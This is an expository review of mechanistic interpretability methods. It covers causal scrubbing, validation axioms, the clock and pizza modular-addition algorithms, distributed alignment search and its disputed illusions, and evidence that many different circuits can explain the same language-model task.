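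Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces states with ones that the hypothesis treats as equivalent and checks that the network's performance doesn't change. If $L$ holds only the sum of the first two numbers, we can replace its state from 1 + 2 + 3 with its state from 3 + 0 + 8, and the answer should still be 6. The full procedure makes such replacements throughout the network at once, using randomly chosen inputs. It penalises hypotheses that leave out information the network uses, but a hypothesis can easily pass by claiming too little. If we say that every state depends on every detail of the input, we may only swap states between identical inputs, so performance can't change.

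### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Both methods judge a hypothesis by the network's output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) object in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that neither directly checks whether the network's intermediate states match the algorithm's. They propose four axioms, which require one function that converts the network's activations into the algorithm's values and another that converts those values back into activations.

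| Axiom | What researchers check |
| --- | --- |
| Prefix equivalence | The algorithm's first $i$ steps give the values that we read from the network at that point |
| Component equivalence | Step $i$ alone, starting from values read from the network, gives the network's next values |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing the network's first $i$ steps with the algorithm's leaves the output unchanged |
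| Component replaceability | Replacing only step $i$ leaves the output unchanged |

Each axiom allows some error rate $\epsilon$. The prefix axioms are needed because errors can build up across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the whole algorithm could be wrong half the time.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT problems. The input is a logical formula such as "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)", and the network must determine whether any assignment of true or false to the variables makes it true. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network was correct 99.76 per cent of the time.

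One study of a transformer that decides whether five-variable formulas are satisfiable found that the first layer groups the symbols into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to whether particular assignments satisfy the formula, and strong activation in any one of them is enough for the model to answer "satisfiable". This is close to checking every assignment, which is feasible because five variables have only 32 possible assignments.

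The clauses read from the first layer were correct on every test formula, ignoring the order of the two terms in a clause. The 34 neurons were harder to describe. One description listed some assignments for each neuron and predicted that the neuron would fire if any of them satisfied the formula. A more complicated description used decision trees, which also allowed an assignment to make a neuron less active.

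| Description of the neurons | Error in predicting which neurons fire | Error in the output after replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

These figures are upper confidence limits. The lists were much worse at predicting the neurons but slightly better at preserving the output. If Palumbo and colleagues had measured only the output, they would have preferred the lists, even though the lists describe the network's internal states less accurately.

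The output errors were low partly because Palumbo and colleagues set firing neurons to 2 when they put the algorithm's values back into the network, even though they counted any activation above 0.5 as firing. Without this boost, replacing the neurons changed the answer for about 13 per cent of formulas with the lists and 25 per cent with the decision trees. The algorithm describes the network's logic well, but the network also depends on how strongly each neuron fires, which the algorithm's true and false values leave out.

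### Clocks and pizzas

Small networks trained on arithmetic are useful for testing whether two networks run the same algorithm, because researchers can check every possible input. In modular addition, the network adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number $p$. With $p = 12$ this is clock arithmetic, so 10 + 3 = 1.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does this with $p = 113$. The network places each number on a circle, at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. It then adds the two angles with identities from trigonometry, such as

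$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. With only one circle, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998 and the right one 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different frequencies, because an answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

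Palumbo and colleagues found that this account passed all four of their axioms, with no errors on the test inputs. But for the step that adds the angles, they had counted two states as equal if they led to the same later results. When they instead compared the values to one decimal place, the algorithm and the network disagreed on essentially every input. The account therefore describes everything that determines the answer, but not the exact values the network computes.

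Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a very similar network can use a different procedure. They call Nanda's algorithm the clock. Their own network had constant attention, so it couldn't use attention to multiply its inputs as the clock requires. It also places numbers on circles, but then it takes the average of the two points. This midpoint lies inside the circle, at

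$$\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, but it can be on either side of the centre. Doubling its angle removes this ambiguity, because opposite directions then coincide. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because the midpoints for each answer lie in two opposite slices.

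The pizza has a weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, but the first sum is 8 and the second is 10, so the network can't distinguish them from this circle alone. The formula for the pizza's scores includes this weakness as an extra factor:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

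For 3 + 5 on a clock face, the factor is 0.87, and for 1 + 7 it is 0.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two algorithms apart in networks with $p = 59$. The correct answer's logit depended strongly on $a - b$ in the constant-attention network, as the pizza formula predicts, but not in an ordinary transformer. When they kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent. With only its main circle, the network was right 32.8 per cent of the time and failed completely at certain values of $a - b$. With three circles, it was right 91.4 per cent of the time.

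The circles and the correct answers alone would have given no reason to suspect a second algorithm. Not all networks use one of these two algorithms, either. Some that Zhong and colleagues trained used several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others didn't arrange the numbers in circles at all.

Their account also didn't explain how the MLP block doubles the angle, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out. They had only confirmed that it does, by computing the block's output for every possible input. The later paper explains the doubling as a form of numerical integration, in which a sum over neurons approximates an integral.

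### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

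Mathematicians call such evenly spaced lists cosets. A prime number like 59 can't be split up this way, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets as sets of numbers that are close together when we go round the circle in steps of a certain size. They prove that a first-layer neuron that follows a simple wave pattern is active only on an approximate coset containing the right answer. Neurons with different frequencies pick out different approximate cosets, and the right answer is the number that all of these cosets contain.

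This theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of $p$. Logarithmic curves fit the numbers found in clocks, pizzas and ordinary MLPs very well. After rescaling, neurons from all three kinds of network also looked very similar.

McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and pizza circuits to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. The comparison seems right for the overall strategy, but the circuits also differ in their output. A pizza circuit favors the correct answer less strongly when the two numbers being added are on opposite sides of a circle. To predict which sums a network will get wrong when some of its circles are missing, we need the description that distinguishes clocks from pizzas.

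Researchers have also disagreed about networks that combine permutations (rearrangements of a list). In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that these networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices, much as clock networks add angles. They argued that one algorithm of this kind covers both permutations and modular addition. According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead.

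One coset contains all the permutations that move item 1 to place 3. If the first permutation moves item 1 to place 4, and the second moves whatever is in place 4 to place 3, their combination belongs to this coset. By working out enough such facts, a network could identify the combined permutation without multiplying whole matrices.

These two accounts are hard to tell apart because they overlap. In the usual matrix for a permutation, the entry in row 3 and column 1 is 1 if the permutation moves item 1 to place 3, and 0 if it doesn't. The permutations that make this move form a coset, so a neuron that tracks the entry also tracks membership in that coset. Finding such neurons is consistent with both accounts, so researchers also have to show how later parts of the network use them.

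Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) compared the explanations by using each to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. If we understand a network's structure, we should be able to do this without running it on every pair of permutations. The minimum is calculated from the network's weights, so a poor explanation leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Wu's group obtained useful guarantees for many networks from a new explanation that drew on both earlier ones, but not from the earlier ones alone. Proving such a guarantee is a demanding test of whether an explanation is complete enough to account for the network's accuracy, although two different explanations could both pass.

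### Searching for a variable spread over many neurons

To swap a variable, a researcher has to know where it is. It may not have its own neurons, because a network can store it along a direction that mixes hundreds of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction from data. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the states on the base and source inputs, and $d$ is a direction of length 1, the patched state is

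$$h_b + \left(d \cdot (h_s - h_b)\right) d$$

This changes the state only along $d$. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $d$ until the patched network gives the algorithm's answers as often as possible. It can also learn several directions together.

DAS chooses the direction for producing the right answers, so it might succeed by finding the variable or by finding some other way to control the output.

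*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how the second can happen, using a network with three hidden units that copies its input. On input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The first unit is causally disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit.

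Now suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the state from 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is exactly the output we would expect from replacing the input, although the patch leaves the third unit unchanged. The patch switched on the second unit using information about the input from the first.

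The same paper argues that this happens in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. DAS found a direction in the MLP block of layer 8 that seemed to carry the position of the repeated name, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value, so a fall of 100 per cent would mean the two names had equal logits.

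| What the patch replaced | MLP block | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP block, the direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole block didn't move the answer the intended way at all. In the residual stream, the direction passed both checks. MLP blocks are especially prone to the problem because each one in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,304 disconnected dimensions that a patch can act through.

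### Whether the dormant pathway is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the supposedly correct direction in the toy network also fails the test in the last row of the table. Part of the third unit's direction is disconnected, because some combined changes to the second and third units cancel out in the output. If we remove that part and patch from 5 into 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore also count the third unit as an illusion, even though it is the only unit the network uses to compute its output.

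They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 small weak. Patching the MLP direction made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as finding nothing. They had seen IIA of around 85 per cent in other work on how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* had already answered this point by arguing that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so one that consistently removes nearly half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

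The reply shows that removing the disconnected part is an unreliable test, but this doesn't explain the result for the whole MLP block, which doesn't depend on that test. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* accepts that the block could contain two position signals that normally cancel out, and that DAS could have isolated one of them, but finds it implausible that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

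*Parasite Features* (2026) gives a cleaner, hypothetical case. A network uses the number of the subject (singular or plural) to choose the form of the verb, and an added neuron records the subject's gender but has no effect on anything. A direction halfway between this neuron and the direction for number will still make gender seem to control the verb. There is no second signal to discover here, since the added neuron does nothing.

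### When a part does more than the whole

The table has another odd feature. In the residual stream, patching one direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, find that this is common and explain why. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two states, and $w$ the rate at which the output changes as the state changes. For small changes,

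$$\text{effect of the whole state} = w \cdot \Delta, \qquad \text{effect along } d = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

If we split the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. For a single pair of inputs, the largest possible effect of one direction is

$$\frac{w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert \Delta \rVert}{2}$$

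In the toy network, replacing the whole state raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. The formula gives a change of 8.3, so replacing the state along some direction would raise the output to 9.3, more than replacing the input would. Optimizing an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects will find such directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. On a film-review task, directions trained with the usual objective produced 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect in six small models. When they changed only the objective, to target the effect of replacing the input, the learned directions' effects came close to that target, so most of the excess came from the usual objective.

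Earlier in the network, DAS can find effects where the network seems to have none. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,630 places in six models where patching the whole state had no clear positive effect, even in combination with another part of the same layer. DAS produced a clear effect at 4,300 of them. They advise researchers to report the effect of patching the whole state alongside every effect learned with DAS, and not to conclude that the network uses a place if only the learned patch works there.

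This check compares only the sizes of effects, so it can't detect every false variable. In the toy network, the direction through the dormant unit has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. The direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream has a larger effect than the whole state, but what researchers know about the heads before and after it also supports it. An effect larger than the whole state's doesn't show that a direction is wrong, but it is a reason not to treat a larger effect as stronger evidence.

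### Matching any algorithm to any network

DAS looks only for directions, or for flat subspaces made up of several directions. A network might store a variable in a more complicated way, so it seems reasonable to allow more flexible maps between its states and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any reversible map at all, the test becomes meaningless. Every algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under five conditions:

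- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always lead to different states, in every layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The adding network shows roughly why. Each input leaves a unique state, so a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. It maps the state left by 1 + 2 + 3 to "the first two add up to 3, and the third is 3". The swap replaces the first sum with 9, and the map must then turn the result back into a network state. It can use any state from which the network answers 12, and the conditions guarantee that one exists. The swap therefore succeeds even if the network never added the first two numbers, because the map contains the algorithm.

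*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) concludes that with unrestricted maps, "every neural network implements every algorithm". It adds that the same probably holds for philosophers' earlier causal accounts of what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation.

The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, and researchers might never find it in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps on the name-completion task, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the giver's name came first or second. The most flexible maps reached nearly perfect IIA even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. On hierarchical equality, the maps reached over 80 per cent IIA in a random network.

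DAS, which uses linear maps, gave more sensible results. In the largest Pythia model, its IIA rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But using only linear maps assumes that networks store information in linear form, so a failed search could mean either that the network doesn't use the algorithm or that it stores the variable in some other way. In the network trained on hierarchical equality, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while flexible maps did well in all three. Either the third layer still held the variables in a form that linear maps couldn't reach, or the flexible maps were doing the computation themselves.

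Assigning variables to separate neurons is also an assumption, and a stricter one. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible a map should be, and recommend deciding case by case. Even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they can also learn part of the task themselves.

Another safeguard is to test the map on inputs unlike its training inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its IIA was low. A lookup table would fail this way, but a map that had found a general record of which name came first should still work.

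## Rival circuits for one task, and shared circuits across tasks

Sutter and colleagues' proof that any algorithm can match any network relies on unlimited flexibility in the maps it uses. But ordinary tests can also accept many explanations of the same behaviour, which is easiest to see in networks small enough for researchers to try every possible circuit.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

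In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can be combined to compute XOR in several ways. For example, one combination checks that "A or B" and "not both A and B" are both true, while another checks that either "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true.

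They looked for explanations in two ways. The first started from circuits. They ran every subgraph of the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in a circuit, accepting a gate if some cut-off on the neuron's activation reproduced the gate's values. The circuits had an average of 535.8 acceptable interpretations each, and 45,543 in total.

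One study started with two algorithms for computing XOR and searched a network for groups of neurons that matched either algorithm under every interchange intervention. It found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

Some of these explanations hardly differ. In another of their XOR networks, two of the listed interpretations differ on a single neuron, whose inputs are "not both" and "neither". In one interpretation the neuron computes OR, and in the other it copies its first input. These gates give different outputs only when "not both" is false and "neither" is true, which no input to the network can produce. An intervention could still separate them by taking the first value from a run on (1, 1) and the second from a run on (0, 0). The count of circuits may also be too high, since a working circuit can still work after a useless connection is added. But neither point explains how two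 different algorithms both passed the interchange test.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median network had 38 interpreted circuits with two neurons per hidden layer, and 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, which might limit the alternatives in the same way, but they are vastly larger.

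### Searching for a second circuit

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but we can search for a circuit that avoids one we have already found. Xi Chen and colleagues did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, mostly in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, the method that trains a mask over the edges and sets everything outside the circuit to zero. Each edge $e$ has an adjustable number $l_e$, which the function $\sigma$ converts to a value between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. Training rewards circuits that do the task on their own, use few edges, and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task.

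After finding a first circuit $R$, they repeated the search with an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

$|E|$ is the number of edges in the model. Every edge of the first circuit now carries a larger penalty than other edges, so the search reuses one only if it helps enough to outweigh that penalty.

For the name-completion task, this produced two stand-alone circuits:

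| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 edges found in at least one of them. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two searches from different starting values gave circuits that overlapped by 18.5 per cent, so the penalty is needed to find circuits this different. With the penalty, the same procedure found pairs that overlapped by 5.1 to 11.0 per cent on eight other benchmarks, most of them about grammar.

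This is strong evidence that a small, perfectly accurate circuit needn't be the only one, but weaker evidence that the two circuits use different parts of the model. Circuit A uses about 68 per cent of the graph's nodes and circuit B 73 per cent, and their nodes overlap by 64.2 per cent. The circuits differ mainly in the connections between components.

The definition of success is also lenient, since a circuit only has to give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a stricter definition leaves fewer alternative circuits. Across runs of Edge Pruning from different random seeds, any two circuits overlapped by at least 34 per cent when they had to match the model's full predictions, but by as little as 6.4 per cent when they only had to choose the right name.

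ACDC also gave different circuits when only the order in which it tested the heads within a layer changed. When the removed edges carried values from other prompts, 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run appeared in every run. When the removed edges carried zeros, 302 of 6,951 did.

### A circuit with three edges

If a task had one essential set of edges, repeated searches should keep finding it. Chen and colleagues ran the penalised search twenty times on the name task. The circuits averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy, but of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all twenty. They take this as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core.

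But twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,000 edges. The 11 edges also scored over 90 per cent on their own. That looks a lot like a small common core, plus edges that vary from one search to the next.

Chen and colleagues then searched these 11 edges for the smallest subset that still worked. They found a chain of three that was right 86.7 per cent of the time:

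1. The tokens' starting vectors feed the first MLP block.
2. The first MLP block feeds the values of head 7 in layer 10.
3. That head writes to the output.

This head suppresses copying. In the intact model, it attends to "Mary" and lowers the logit for "Mary", even though that is the right answer. So how can a circuit built around this head complete the sentence correctly?

Zero ablation has probably changed what the head does. The circuit keeps only the input to the head's values. The head's queries and keys receive no input, so they are the same at every position, and the head spreads its attention evenly. It then lowers the logit of every token in the sentence. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the logit for "John" should fall about twice as far. The circuit gets the right answer by penalising repetition, without any of the steps the name movers use to find "Mary".

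If this is right, a stand-alone circuit can do a task in a way that the model doesn't. High accuracy under zero ablation shows what the components can do together under conditions that never occur in the full model.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the three edges. Accuracy stayed at 99.8 per cent or more when they removed any one edge from the full model, and fell to about 31 per cent when they removed any two. They conclude that no single edge is essential. But the edges form a chain, so removing one breaks it as completely as removing two. The loss of the chain therefore can't explain the drop to 31 per cent, and the result provides little evidence about whether the intact model relies on the chain.

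With all three edges banned, the search found no circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy on the mixed task. Separate searches on sentences grouped by the order of the names did find good circuits, which the paper presents as further evidence that the edges can be replaced. However, splitting the sentences makes the task easier. If the giver is always the second name mentioned, a circuit can succeed by copying the first, without detecting which name is repeated.

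### A counting argument

Chen and colleagues suggest that we should expect many circuits because there are so many subsets of edges. They call this the distributive dense circuit hypothesis. Suppose each edge adds a fixed vector to the logits, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' vectors. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, two circuits must have nearly the same sum. With $E$ edges in the model and $s$ in each circuit, this is certain when

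$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

Here $B$ is the most that one edge can add to a logit, $\delta$ is the difference we are willing to ignore, and $D$ is the number of logits we track across all prompts. A stricter version of the inequality guarantees that two such circuits also share few edges. If the right answer leads by more than twice the possible error, small differences between a circuit and the model won't change the prediction.

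The argument makes it plausible that a task's circuit isn't unique, but doesn't establish this for GPT-2 small. It shows that two circuits agree with each other, but their agreement with the full model is a separate assumption. It's also doubtful that the edges' effects are additive when we remove 96 per cent of them, because later components then receive very different inputs.

The guarantee also disappears when there are many prompts. The proof counts one edge for each head and each MLP block, of which GPT-2 small has 156, so there are at most $2^{156}$ possible circuits. With 156 prompts and only two distinguishable outcomes on each, there are $2^{156}$ possible patterns of results, enough for each circuit to have a different one. Counting alone therefore no longer guarantees that two circuits match, though they may still do so by chance or because the model is redundant.

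### One copying task, 75 circuits

The two circuits for completing names differ in structure, but nobody has shown that they compute the answer differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this kind of question using a task for which we would expect a single method, copying from a random sequence. The prompt contains six tokens, then ten unrelated ones, then the first five again, and the model must predict the sixth.

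The experiment varied only how common the words were. Four conditions each used words from a single frequency band, and a fifth, the control, mixed all four bands. ACDC ran three times in each condition, with new words each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

At first, the circuits seemed specialised. Two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands, by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points depending on the model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger than circuits for common words. In the largest model, circuits for rare words reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached only 71.7 per cent on rare words.

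To see whether these differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions. They added the edges found in only one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{average gain in the other conditions}}{\text{gain in the condition where the edges were found}}$$

If the added edges were specific to rare words, they should help much less with common ones, and transfer should be low. In the largest model, the edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points in their own condition and 73.3 points in the other conditions, a transfer of 97 per cent. Across the five models, transfer ranged from 81 to 97 per cent. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

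Edges found in only one condition rarely appeared in more than one of that condition's three runs, and only about 1 per cent appeared in all three. The shared edges seem to need some additional connections to work well, but many different connections seem to suffice. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to close at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap in the four larger models.

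The part of the circuit shared by every condition also includes the familiar copying mechanism. In the largest model, this part contained all 25 heads with the induction attention pattern.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts with words of different frequencies, and checked whether the model now gave the other prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94 per cent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same frequency band. These figures are for the layer where swapping worked best, which was always late in the network. By layer 23 of 24, the state may already contain the answer. In that case, the experiment shows only that the model stores its answers in the same form, and it could still have found them in different ways.

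They call the mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization". In a smaller replication with subject-verb agreement, transfer was 94 to 99 per cent. Circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger in that replication, so the size difference seems specific to the copying task.

### Could the tests have detected two mechanisms?

High transfer would mean little if the method always produced it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven of the ten models learned both rules.

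They checked that the rules used different parts of the model by ablating whole groups of components. In six of the seven models, removing the attention heads after the first layer disrupted copying but not the table, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. They ran the circuit search only on these six.

| | Copying words of different frequencies | Copying or using a memorised table |
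| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap of circuits from the same condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap of circuits from different conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer of condition-specific edges | 81% to 97% | −6% |

The negative transfer means that edges specific to one rule were slightly harmful under the other. So the method can distinguish mechanisms as different as these. But this is an easy case, because one rule relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Two sets of heads that copy in subtly different ways would be much harder to tell apart.

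### Scoring connections or whole components

How unique a circuit looks also depends on what we count as part of it. If a search selects one of a head's fifty outgoing edges, edge-level evaluation keeps only that one, while source-level evaluation keeps all fifty.

Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all five conditions in both ways, and accuracy was 12 to 62 per cent at the edge level and 51 to 99 per cent at the source level. The difference was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and far greater in the largest, where someone using only source-level scores would think the common edges were nearly sufficient.

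They recommend edge-level scores as the main measure, which is right if the claim is about particular connections. If a researcher claims only that certain heads do the task, it's reasonable to let those heads communicate normally. But testing the heads doesn't justify conclusions about the connections between them. For example, the two circuits for completing names look quite similar if we compare their nodes but almost unrelated if we compare their edges.

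### The same components in different tasks

Circuits for different tasks can also share many components. Jack Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-2 Medium's circuit for completing names shares 78 per cent of its heads with its circuit for naming the colours of objects. Philipp Mondorf and colleagues found in 2025 that similar operations on strings of text have overlapping circuits, which can be combined to carry out more complex operations. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that researchers have taken such overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm. But a component might appear in both circuits only because the model needs it for every task.

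To separate these possibilities, Li and Subramani included tasks with little in common: addition, Boolean logic, completing names, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10 per cent of components with the largest estimated effects. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half the examples. They did this once with heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with single neurons.

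They measured consistency by how much of each example's selection belonged to the task's circuit. For specificity, they set a circuit to zero and measured the fall in accuracy. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, then

$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that removing a task's own circuit does no more harm than removing another task's circuit. They estimated the components' effects with EAP-IG and with a related method, relevance patching (RelP):

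| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

On most tasks, removing the circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than removing random components of the same types, so these circuits were not arbitrary sets of parts. But removing one task's circuit did similar damage to other tasks.

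MLP blocks account for much of the overlap between circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components shared by the circuits for all six tasks, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant tokens in every task. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block while using different neurons.

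This also limits what the result implies about earlier claims. Merullo and colleagues counted only heads, so the sharing they found can't be due to MLP blocks. The shared heads might still be ones that many unrelated tasks need, and comparing only two tasks can't rule that out.

Components found in only one of two tasks' circuits can still matter for other tasks. Li and Subramani tested this by removing such components separately. Removing those for addition eliminated 95 per cent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, removal harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

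The low consistency of neurons is less discouraging than it looks. The selection for a single example contained roughly 30,000 neurons, so even 4 per cent is more than a thousand. Some neurons should also change from one example to the next, because a neuron that responds to a particular name or number matters only when that name or number appears. Removing the few neurons that did recur damaged their own task far more than the other tasks, except in name completion, where removing the neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy.

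The choice of method affected circuit overlap more than the choice of task did. For heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. We therefore can't tell from the overlap of two circuits whether a model does two tasks the same way, unless we know how much the circuits would overlap for other reasons.

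### Many mechanisms, or one mechanism sampled many ways?

If two nearly separate circuits can each complete the name, the model might contain two mechanisms that both operate whenever it does the task. Chen and colleagues favour something like this, arguing that the rival circuits are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over when others fail.

The other possibility is that the model has one mechanism spread over many redundant connections. Any search for a small circuit keeps only enough of these connections to get the answer right, so different searches find different parts of the same mechanism.

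Running each circuit alone can't decide between these possibilities, because both predict that the circuits will work. It also can't show that both circuits are active in the intact model, since running one alone means switching off everything else. We need to remove circuits from an otherwise working model. Let A and B be the two circuits, and leave the edges they share in place throughout:

| What we remove | If A and B are separate mechanisms | If both are samples of one redundant mechanism |
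| --- | --- | --- |
| All of A | Little harm, because B still works | Harm depends on how much redundancy is left |
| All of A and all of B | The model fails, unless there is a third mechanism | More harm than removing A alone |
| A random half of A and a random half of B | More harm than removing all of A, because both are damaged | About as much harm as removing all of A |

The last row is the most informative because it involves about the same number of edges as the first. Whether the missing edges all come from one circuit should matter a great deal if A and B are separate, but much less if the edges are interchangeable parts of one mechanism. This prediction assumes that each circuit needs most of its own edges, which researchers could check by removing random halves of each circuit while it runs alone. They should also replace the edges' values with values from other prompts rather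 than zeros, so that the damage reflects lost information.

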